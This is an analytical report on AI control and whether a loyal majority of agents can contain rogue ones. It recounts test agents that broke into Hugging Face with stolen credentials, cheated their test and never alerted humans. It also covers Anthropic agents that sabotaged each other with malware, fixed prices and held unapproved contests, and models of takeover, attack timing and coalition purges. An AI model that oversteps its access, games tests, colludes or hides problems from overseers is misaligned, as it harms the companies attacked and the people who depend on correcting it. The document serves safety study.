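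In one case, an agent that had gained access to somebody's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to see it. It first asked the other agents on the board to consent or veto. One vetoed, reasoning that the owner would probably not want the email and that sending it would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). The first agent obeyed the veto.

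One agent had thus prevented another's harmful act without human help, which is what the majority argument depends on. But the agent that objected was itself one of the attackers. Judging by the name that the agent asking for consent wrote down, it appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face login details and made the first breakthrough in the attack. It objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company. The veto also worked only because the other agent had asked for permission and was willing to accept the answer, and the five rogues on the company's network would do neither.

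### Why no agent alerted a human

An agent that refuses to join an attack can still warn someone who could stop it. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to what the others were doing. They found between three and six, none of which sent a warning.

One agent that found exposed login details reasoned that reporting them wasn't its task. Another asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered "No user", because no person was in its session. A third decided to stop using data that others had obtained improperly, but concluded that it had no way to report this outside. None of the three looked for a way to report what they had found. Other agents took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. One of them called on the board for urgent containment after seeing a private security key in some logs.

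The lack of a channel for reporting probably doesn't explain much by itself. These agents had found their way onto the internet and into another company's servers, and at least one could send email, so they could presumably have reached a person with the same effort. Still, the company with a hundred agents could easily give each of them an obvious channel, such as a command that wakes an engineer. This would help an agent that wants to report but sees no way to. An agent that thinks reporting is not its job would also need instructions to report, and one that regards the other agents as its superiors might ask them before reporting.

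### How the attackers kept order

In theory, agents that look after their own interests will leave costly work for the group to others. The agents on the message board mostly did not. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. (Many of these volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have thought they were giving up little.)

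Much of the agents' work followed assignments. One agent with a large computing allowance sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. They wrote "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. When the missing agent returned, it thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work well. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead, and some agents ignored requests to hold.

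Agents pressed each other to volunteer for risky experiments and to keep their promises. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents with little of their allowance left. When one agent tried to delay a promised experiment by two hours, another told it that the result would help hundreds of agents and added, "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the reluctant agent weighed its wish to keep running against fairness to the others and apparently decided to go through with the experiment.

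On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Several agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys by the end of that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures had the weaknesses one would expect from the Byzantine generals problem. Nobody had certified the first identities, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

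To some degree, the agents on the board could tell who was speaking, divided up the work, respected objections and were willing to give something up for the group. They used these practices to cheat and to attack a company, but a loyal majority would need most of them too. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain almost any norm, and the persuasion and promises that held this group together seem able to do much the same.

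Training may explain part of this readiness to cooperate. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some cases. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its models deferred to each other partly because it had trained them as subagents, which work for a coordinating agent. If so, the agents treated a stranger's message on an unauthorised board somewhat like an instruction from a legitimate coordinator. A rogue agent on the company's network could exploit this habit by assigning tasks to other agents.

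### What ended the attack

No agent ended the attack by opposing it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut many of the agents down, but they don't know what it was. On July 13, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems. Some noticed that they had lost access, and one posted the news on the board.

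Human oversight at OpenAI was slow too. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company detected suspicious activity on July 19 and began to contain it the next day. It had missed earlier chances. On June 27, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents used the software service so heavily that it became unavailable, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on July 7. Incident responders did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

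A warning from an agent on the evening of July 8 would have come almost eleven days before OpenAI noticed anything. But staff might have ignored it, because they had decided in June that a similar message board was no reason to stop a test.

The investigators' conclusions also depend heavily on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and sorting. The copies made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them.

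The figures of about 700 attackers and three to six agents that thought of alerting a human both come from such AI searches. Even if the search missed most of the agents that considered a warning, they would still be a tiny share of the 1,300. However, a single missed case would disprove the finding that none sent a warning. The transcripts were slightly incomplete, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account. It gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but did not pay them.

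The setting was also unusual, because OpenAI was using an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The company says the protections in its public products would have detected what was happening. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents in ordinary use would join a rogue group, but it shows that hundreds of capable agents can watch an attack, recognise it as wrong and still offer almost no resistance.

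### Loyal agents in conflict

Agents can also do serious damage when they are all trying to follow their instructions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server. Each copy was told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model they tested.

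All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, some with malicious software. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

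These conflicts began because loyal agents mistook each other for enemies. On the company's network, an agent whose job keeps losing its place in the queue might blame a rogue when the cause is another agent with a conflicting order. Training agents to act quickly against suspected rogues could make such mistakes more common and more harmful. More capable models still had this problem. Mythos-class models were good at ending the dispute, but they were also quick to use force and often locked out the others before making peace.

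A truce isn't always what people would want. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest, which no user had approved, and let the fastest program win. The agent writing its program in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour that program. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. None of the three agents was rogue, so the experiment can't show whether a model that is good at making peace would also stand firm against an agent that deserved no concessions.

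Similar agents can overwhelm a shared system even when they aren't in conflict. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests about 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. To an outside observer, this might look much like five agents grabbing processors, but all the agents were doing it and none had gone rogue.

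### Price-fixing among rivals

David Brin hopes that AIs will keep each other honest because they compete. Anthropic's researchers tested a simple form of competition, which economists call a Bertrand game. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise their own profit. A seller can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, so competition should push prices down towards the wholesale price.

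When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers.

The deterrence condition for exclusion helps to explain why such a deal can last. Suppose that four sellers pay 10 for each item, charge 14 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 100 per round. A seller that charges 13.99 would take all the customers and earn 399 once. If the others then cut their prices to 10 for good, it would earn nothing from the next round on. It gains 299 by breaking the deal and loses 100 in every later round. Keeping the deal therefore pays if

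299 ≤ 100 × *d* / (1 − *d*),

which means that *d*, the weight on the next round, must be at least about 0.75.

The game doesn't refute Brin's plan, because these agents had no reward for exposing each other and nobody to report to. But a reward for whistle-blowing would have to exceed what the agents could earn by keeping quiet together, and they found a profitable arrangement very quickly.

Similar agents don't always collude successfully. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

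### Whom the agents believed

To oppose a rogue, an agent has to know which of its peers to believe. Anthropic tested this with one agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted informants, each of which reported part of the truth, but one of them also lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not told that any of them might lie, but their reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the others. When that rate was raised, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

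A group may also have to believe one member against all the others. In a second test, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts that only individual agents knew should have led the group to choose the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, most agents in the group voted for the better option about 85 per cent of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time.

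If all four agents had voted at random, the better option would have received at least three votes in about 31 per cent of episodes. The groups running the other models did no better than this, or only slightly better, even though their members together held all the facts they needed.

On the company's network, every agent may have seen the forged log that blames agent 31, while only one agent saw one of the five create it. That witness would have to speak up, and the others would have to believe it over the log they had all seen. But a group that readily believes lone witnesses is also easier for a lone liar to mislead. Anthropic says that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix the failure in one of its two tests and worsen the failure in the other. Institutions such as courts and reputations help people decide when to trust a lone witness, but agents have few equivalents.

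Mythos 5 did best in both tests, which is encouraging for the second premise. However, Anthropic was testing its own models, and its groups consisted of copies of one Claude model. Anthropic's researchers expect agents from different developers, with different experiences, to act less alike.

### How training affects reporting and restraint

Models other than OpenAI's have also coordinated without permission. Anderson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. He argues that developers should worry about "sudden turns", in which many agents start to misbehave in the same situation though none had a harmful aim beforehand. A monitor built on the same model might start misbehaving too, so he recommends monitors from other model families.

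Anderson also expects rogue groups to have bigger aims than single rogue agents, because an agent with an ambitious aim is more likely to need help and so has more reason to recruit others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this only in part. They sought each other out when stuck, but their aim was still to pass a test. His argument is speculative, but if he is right, a majority will seldom face rogues that act alone.

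Developers can't solve this just by training agents to ignore each other. According to Anderson, agents trained to cooperate may follow a rogue group, while agents trained to resist manipulation may become stubborn or ruthless. When Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business. He adds that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8.

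*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) examines how training agents as a team affects reporting. The researchers built small organisations in which one agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same model, and training rewards them for the group's result. At several points during training, the researchers placed the agents in three situations involving a takeover from humans, a cyberattack and whistleblowing.

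The agents almost always refused to do harm. None took control from humans or joined the cyberattack, and at every stage of training at least 99 per cent of those in the role of engineer refused to sign a falsified safety report. But as training went on, the agents told humans about the takeover and the cyberattack less and less often. In the whistleblowing situation, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the group, but their experiments did not isolate the cause. They plan to try rewarding such contact.

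These agents behaved much better than those that attacked Hugging Face, but they might not have contained a rogue. If ninety-five agents on the company's network refuse to help the five but tell nobody, the five can carry on. A developer that tests only whether its agents refuse harmful requests would miss this weakness, because the agents' refusal rate stayed near 100 per cent while they reported less often.

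Agents in some groups have resisted more actively. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of how agents respond to impossible tasks and peer pressure, recounts that Paglieri and colleagues observed large groups of AI research agents in which ways of cheating spread through shared infrastructure. Other agents in these groups independently began to blow the whistle and enforce norms. Agents can therefore develop the kind of restraint that was almost absent on the message board, although here too the cheating had already begun to spread.

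## Whether numbers can outweigh capability and a head start

Loyal agents that detect a rogue minority and fight it together can still lose. A small side can beat a large one if each of its members is more capable, if it starts earlier, or if attacking takes less effort than defending. Simple mathematical models give rough estimates of how much these advantages matter and when the majority's larger numbers can make up for them.

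### Ninety agents against ten

Around the start of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better the fighters in a small force must be to beat a large one. The answer depends on how many fighters can engage at once.

Suppose ninety loyal agents fight ten rogues, one duel at a time. If all the agents are equally effective, the two sides lose about the same number, so about eighty loyal agents remain when the last rogue is gone. Under this *linear law*, a side's strength is its number of agents multiplied by the effectiveness of each, so each rogue must be nine times as effective as a loyal agent for the fight to be even.

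Now suppose that every agent can attack any opponent from the start. Let *L* and *R* be the numbers of loyal and rogue agents still active, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one loyal agent and one rogue disable opponents. Then

d*L*/d*t* = −*bR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*aL*,

so *aL*² − *bR*² stays the same throughout the fight, and the loyal side wins if *aL*² is larger than *bR*². With ninety against ten, the squares are 8,100 and 100, so each rogue must be 81 times as effective. At equal effectiveness, the loyal side would win and lose less than one agent. Numbers count twice under this *square law*, because the larger side attacks more often and each loss takes away a smaller part of its strength.

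The square law favours a majority only if all its members fight at once. If the ninety arrive in nine groups of ten, the rogues can fight each group separately and win overall if they are more than 9 times as effective. If the ninety arrive in three groups of thirty, the rogues must be more than 27 times as effective. Slow agreement or reluctant members could therefore remove most of the majority's advantage, even if every agent eventually fought.

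Rogues might also exceed a factor of 81 without being more intelligent. Suppose an ordinary agent needs ten minutes to get a peer's access withdrawn, while an agent with an administrator's password can do it in five seconds. The password makes its holder 120 times as effective at this task.

Neither law fits a conflict between AIs well. Both assume that the two sides wear each other down at steady rates, that nobody joins after the fight has begun, and that defeated fighters stay out. But an AI agent can start new copies of itself, and a disabled agent can come back from a backup. An attacker may also take over an opponent and use it. A single attack may disable every agent that runs on the same software, in which case ninety identical agents are little harder to beat than one.

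Carlsmith is unsure how large an advantage a superintelligent AI would have over many fast, easily copied AIs only somewhat better than humans. He argues that weaker AIs would already have improved computer security and tested the monitoring systems by the time it arrived, and that some might be watching it. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over the world if capabilities rose very fast. He also expects that heavily restricting such an AI would take a lot of work of roughly superintelligent quality. If so, adding weaker agents may not help beyond a certain point. Lanchester's laws don't include such a limit, because under both of them enough weak fighters always win.

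### What a head start is worth

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who proposed the ten-percent thought experiment, also model timing. In their model, two AIs develop one after the other, and the first tries to disable the second before the second can complete a defence. The lag time, *LT*, is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. The attack time, *AT*, is how long a fully developed AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, and the defence time, *DT*, is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence.

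Each AI takes the same time, *TT*, to develop. Counting from the moment the first AI's development begins, the earliest attack comes after *TT* + *AT* and the earliest defence after *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. The development time cancels out, so the attacker prevails if

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

A defender that works exactly as fast as the attacker therefore loses if there is any lag. It also cannot recover, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers an undefended opponent.

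Their first numerical example is about someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long as the attack time. This person might assign probabilities to the possible orders of the three times as follows:

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the attacker prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
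| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |

The attacker's chance of winning is therefore at least 92 per cent. Ninety of those percentage points come from the cases in which the lag is the longest of the three, so this defender gains little from a defence taking half as long as an attack.

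The second example assumes that each of the three times follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with its own average and spread. The times are given in days, but any unit works. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the defence comes 57 days too late on average and the attacker is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the defence is ready 12 days early on average. The standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1 days, which combine to √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The attacker wins only if the combined variation favours it by more than 12 days, which has a probability of about 0.3 per cent.

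Scarce resources can also help the defender. Suppose *AT* is 100, *DT* is 50 and *LT* is 51. The attacker wins narrowly, because the attack takes 100 and the defence is ready after 51 + 50 = 101. If a shortage of computing power makes both attack and defence take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready after 51 + 75 = 126, so the defender wins. The shortage helps the defender only because defending takes less time than attacking. If a defence takes as long as an attack, the attacker wins however much the shortage slows both.

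Engineers can also give the defender a head start by finding and fixing weaknesses before they release an AI. In the example without scarcity, shortening the defence time from 50 to 48 would change the result.

A short lag can also turn into a large difference in capability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would have a superintelligent AI three months before its rival reached the crossover point. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model, this difference in capability doesn't matter, because only timing determines whether an attack succeeds. A model that also included each side's strength would favour the leader more.

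### More than two AIs

The simple model assumes that there are only two AIs and that both know which is ahead. Only the leader can attack and only the other can defend, though either can do something else instead, and both act as soon as they can. An attack always succeeds against an opponent with no defence and always fails against one with a completed defence. There is a single round, neither AI knows what the other has chosen, and they can't bargain.

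The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this picture. The agents needed about a day to break in and Hugging Face needed about two more to lock them out, so the defenders would have been late even without a lag. But Hugging Face got its systems back, which couldn't happen in a model with a single decisive round. A majority that loses the first round can still win later if the early damage is repairable.

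Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later let both AIs choose whether to attack, defend or pursue other goals. If the AI that is behind attacks, it succeeds only if *LT* + *AT* < *DT*, and it risks being undefended when the leader strikes. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead therefore has more reason to defend. For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities, though this uncertainty would also make it harder for loyal agents to judge which rogues they could beat.

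An attacker trying to defeat several rivals must meet the condition for each one separately and divide its resources among the attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that larger numbers make it less likely that one AI will defeat all the others. How much less likely depends on how different the rivals are. Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of defeating each of ten rivals. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all ten is about 11 per cent. If all ten run the same vulnerable software, so that an attack that works on one works on all, the chance stays at 80 per cent.

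In this model, one surviving rival is enough to prevent a total victory, but keeping a rogue in check also requires limiting the harm it does. A completed defence protects only the AI that built it, so a rogue that failed against one rival could still have disabled nine others, or harmed people who had no defence. The model is therefore better evidence that having many AIs protects against one of them taking over the rest than that a majority could restrain a rogue.

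Loyal AIs may also be slower than rogue ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the constraints that keep an AI aligned make it slightly less capable. If these constraints slowed development or defence, a rogue AI could start later and still attack first. More developers would shorten the average lag between AIs, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that people would then find it harder to detect and disable every dangerous system.

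### Attack and defence as investment grows

A head start matters most when attacks are quick and defences slow, and this can change as both sides put more into the conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model the change for software vulnerabilities, the weaknesses through which attackers break in. Suppose some software has *N* vulnerabilities, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*. Each side finds its share at random, and defenders fix everything they find. The expected number that attackers find and defenders miss is

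*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose there are ten vulnerabilities. If attackers and defenders each find one, the attackers can expect 0.9 usable vulnerabilities, because the two sides have probably found different ones. The expected number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if both find all ten. More investment by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

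They find the same pattern in a model of invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and attackers need more than twice the defenders' force at a point to break through. With one unit on each side, the defenders put a tenth of a unit at every point, the attackers send everything to one point, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With five, none do, because the defenders have half a unit at every point and the attackers can't fit more than twice that at any point.

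On the company's network, the ninety-five loyal agents can do far more work than the five rogues. If each agent finds one vulnerability that no other agent on its side has found, and the software has 100, the loyal agents miss only five. The rogues can then expect to find 0.25 of the vulnerabilities that the loyal agents missed, though they still have about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the software has 1,000 vulnerabilities, the rogues can expect to find about 4.5 that the loyal agents missed and are almost certain to find at least one. A majority of nineteen to one therefore offers little protection by itself when the software has many more vulnerabilities than the loyal agents can find.

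The calculation assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if both sides tend to discover the same vulnerabilities, so similarity between AIs could help the majority here. But ninety-five similar agents would also tend to find the same vulnerabilities as one another, and might find far fewer in total than ninety-five independent agents would. The calculation also leaves out the vulnerabilities that new software adds. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find most vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear, and they call the short-term effect ambiguous.

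Defenders must also spend effort searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the encouraging part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, since an attacker that invests something has the advantage over a defender that invests nothing. Loyal agents that spend all day answering customers likewise contribute nothing to the search. This is the free-rider problem again, except that the work has to be done before anyone knows there will be an attack.

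The evidence from 2026 doesn't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help malicious users exploit them, and that it is still an open question how to steer the balance towards safety. Defenders also need to do more than search code, since even finding every software flaw would not have protected the login details that let the agents into Hugging Face.

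*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also notes that the balance can refer to how difficult attacks are, how much damage they do or how tempting it is to attack. A loyal majority might stop most attacks and still lose everything to one that captures the administrator account. The paper recommends spending less effort on deciding which side is ahead and more on technology and policy that favour defence.

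### Why biological attacks are different

When one loyal agent finds a flaw in a program, the developers can protect millions of users by sending a fix to every machine that runs it. Companies can also often restore damaged systems from backups. This gives the majority a second chance after many failures, as long as the rogues haven't taken over the backups or the system that distributes the fixes.

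People are much harder to protect from a new disease or poison. Researchers have to develop a vaccine or treatment, factories have to make it, and doctors have to reach everyone who needs it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker AI had designed. Defenders might therefore fail even with better AI. If progress in the field approached a ceiling, they might not have better AI, and the outcome would depend on whether the technology itself favoured attack or defence.

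The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and some defences, such as masks and air filters, work against many germs at once. But attackers may need to succeed only once. If loyal AIs have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, rogues that make a hundred independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The majority would do better to prevent most attempts, for example by checking who orders dangerous materials, than to rely on responding to an outbreak.

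### Copying the rogues' strategy

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has offered a more hopeful view, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that people with aligned AIs could do anything an unaligned AI with similar resources could do to gain influence over the future. If so, a side with most of the resources should end up with most of the influence.

The example of the hundred agents shows why this might hold. Suppose they all have equal abilities and resources, and the ninety-five loyal ones split into nineteen teams of five. Each team adopts whatever strategy would work best for the five rogues. Twenty equal teams are then using the same strategy, so each can expect a twentieth of the influence at stake, which gives the rogues about 5 per cent and the loyal agents about 95 per cent.

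This argument holds only if the majority has most of the power, not just most of the members. The teams must also start at the same time, because a team can't copy a move that works only for whoever makes it first, such as seizing the only administrator account.

The assumption can also fail when the two sides want different things. A rogue that doesn't care about people can threaten to release a disease unless the others surrender, and loyal AIs can't credibly make the same threat. Such a conflict could also destroy much of what the two sides were competing for, and what remained might be worthless to the people they served.

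Humans need food, clean air and working hospitals throughout the conflict, whereas a rogue AI needs only machines and power. Christiano has suggested that aligned AIs could, at worst, keep people somewhere safe until the fighting was over, but it is hard to see how they could do this for billions of people at short notice. The loyal side would have to use some of its resources to protect people, while the rogues could use those same resources to attack.

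### How restraint slows defenders

Loyal AIs may have to ask permission before they act, and in the timing model the wait adds directly to the defence time. In the example with an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the attacker had a 0.3 per cent chance of winning. If people took another 14 days to approve the defence, it would be ready after 32 days on average, and the attacker's chance would rise to about 68 per cent. In a conflict between computer programs, the times could be minutes instead of days, but the same proportions would give the same result. Waiting overnight for an engineer would then be a very long delay.

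Caring about bystanders can slow defenders even when they don't need approval to act. Suppose the five rogues run copies of themselves on a server that a hospital also uses. Another rogue might shut the server down right away, but loyal agents would first have to move the hospital's work elsewhere. The rogues could choose to hide on such servers for this reason.

People can reduce the delay by approving some actions in advance. The company might let any agent freeze a suspect's access for an hour, but still require an engineer's consent to delete anything. A freeze is easy to undo, so a mistaken one would do limited harm. But the rogues could use the same power to freeze loyal agents, and a forged log could lead agents to freeze many innocent ones. Allowing faster responses also leaves less time for anyone to notice such a mistake.

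Non-agentic systems, which are less likely to pursue power themselves, could also do some of the defending. Carlsmith notes that checking code for backdoors or judging whether a proposed action looks dangerous doesn't seem to require AIs with long-term goals. These systems might find it harder to keep up with a rogue AI that changed its plans during an attack, which is when long approval times do the most harm.

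### Options against a rogue AI that has spread

The options become more drastic once a rogue AI has copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three responses to an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat: setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet globally, and using specialised AI against the rogue. Vermeer chose extreme measures that someone could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice.

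Only the specialised AI resembles a check by peers. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about the paper, describes two versions: a "hunter-killer" AI that would disrupt and destroy the rogue, and "digital vermin", self-modifying programs that would spread through networks and compete with the rogue for computing resources. The hunter-killer resembles LeCun's specialised machine, but it would have to find its opponent's hidden copies as well as defeat it. The vermin would rely on numbers, and would probably take computing power from ordinary users and loyal AIs too. People would also need a way to stop programs designed to spread and change themselves.

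An internet shutdown would stop a rogue AI from spreading through the network, but copies on isolated machines could keep running. It would also prevent loyal AIs in different places from coordinating. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space would destroy electronics on both sides. Either measure could remove much of the majority that people might have relied on, along with services they need to live. The article ranks the specialised AI as likely to do the least collateral damage, though it calls this order arguable and concludes that none of the options is reassuring.

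All three responses come after the rogue has spread. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is more optimistic about protecting critical and digital infrastructure from a superintelligent AI. If such protection worked, it would also help against leaders of a state or company who used an obedient AI to attack. Protecting power stations and water systems would not require loyal AIs to outnumber rogue ones, though loyal AIs could help find weaknesses beforehand.

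## Whether a majority coalition stays together

Ninety-five agents that can shut down five rogues can use the same votes and commands to shut down five innocent agents. Once the rogues are gone, the remaining agents share the network's processors, and each would have more if there were fewer agents. A majority might therefore go on to remove some of its own members, unless the agents have good reason not to turn on each other.

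### Three agents dividing a fixed sum

Suppose agents A, B and C have 300 processors to divide. Any two can impose a division on the third, and each wants as many processors as it can get. An equal split gives each agent 100, but A and B can overturn it by taking 150 each. C now has nothing, so it can offer A 200 processors and keep 100, and both gain. B can then offer C 150 each, which leaves A with nothing, so A has a reason to make the next offer.

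No division is safe from such offers, because at least one agent must have some processors, and the other two can take them and share them so that both end up with more. In game theory, the *core* of a game is the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on for all its members, and the core of this game is empty. Majority voting allows all these moves, so the agents can keep overturning each other's deals without breaking any rule.

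C can keep bargaining only because it still has a vote after losing its processors. If A and B could shut it down for good, each would have to consider what the other might do next.

### Why three members are stable and four are not

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyses ruling groups that can purge their own members in societies whose institutions can't hold politicians to their promises. In a simple version of the model, any group with more than half of a coalition's power can permanently expel the others, and the survivors divide everything in proportion to their power.

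A coalition is *self-enforcing* in this model if no group of members holding more than half of its power could expel the others and then be self-enforcing itself. Because the definition refers to itself, it has to be applied to the smallest coalitions first. A coalition of one is self-enforcing because there is nobody else to expel its member. A coalition of two is self-enforcing only if both members have exactly the same power, since otherwise the stronger member holds more than half and can expel the weaker.

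Suppose three members have powers of 99, 100 and 101. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the other. The weaker one can foresee this, so it refuses to take part. The member with power 100, for example, protects the member with 99, because it would otherwise be alone with the member with 101. It needs no loyalty to do so. The coalition of three is therefore self-enforcing precisely because the pairs within it are not. (This protection disappears if one member has more than half of the power and needs no partner.)

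A fourth member, with power 102, makes the coalition unstable. Any three of the four hold a majority, so they can expel the fourth and raise their shares from about a quarter to about a third. Those three would then be safe from each other. Each member gets a larger share if its partners are weak, so the model predicts that the three weakest members will expel the strongest. With five members of similar power, any three still hold a majority and can expel the other two, which raises their shares from about a fifth to about a third. A coalition of six also shrinks to three, because some group of three will hold slightly more than half of the power.

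A group of seven is stable again. Expelling anyone takes a majority of at least four, but any group of four, five or six would later shrink to three. Only three members of the majority could therefore expect to survive, so the rest would refuse to join, leaving too few to expel anyone.

By the same reasoning, groups of 15, 31 and 63 are stable, each size being one more than twice the previous one. If the ninety-five agents on the company's network have nearly equal power, 63 of them could expel the other 32 and then be safe from each other. The purge would remove more than six innocent agents for every rogue the coalition had stopped.

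Copies of one model on identical machines might have exactly equal power, which changes the stable sizes. Two equal members are safe from each other because neither holds more than half of their combined power. Any two members of a coalition of three can therefore expel the third without risking expulsion themselves, so three is no longer a stable size. The stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A coalition of 95 would still shrink by about a third, to 64. In a small group, however, a tiny difference in power could decide whether a member survives.

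### How AI agents might differ from the model

The model assumes that every member wants a larger share. An agent that cares only about answering customers and already has enough processors gains nothing from a purge. Training might also give agents a firm rule against removing innocent peers, but then the coalition would stay together because of its members' values rather than a balance of power among them.

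Even agents that want more may not get it by expelling others. Suppose four agents together produce work worth 100 units and share it equally. If three expel the fourth and the total stays at 100, each remaining agent's share rises from 25 to about 33. But if the fourth agent produced a quarter of the work, the total falls to 75 and each remaining agent still gets 25. Expelling a member therefore benefits the rest more when they are dividing something that exists without them, such as processors, than when they depend on each other's skills.

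Expulsion may not be permanent either. The company's staff could restore an expelled agent from a backup the next morning, so the others would benefit from the purge for only one night. But the prospect of restoration also weakens the fear of expulsion that keeps a three-member coalition stable. If the member with power 100 knew that the staff would restore it too, it would have less reason to protect the member with 99.

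A coalition of AI agents can also grow more easily than a human ruling group. If one agent in a stable coalition of seven starts an eighth that has its own processors, the coalition becomes unstable, because seven of the eight could then expel the remaining one. Agents that wanted to stay safe would have to control how many agents joined.

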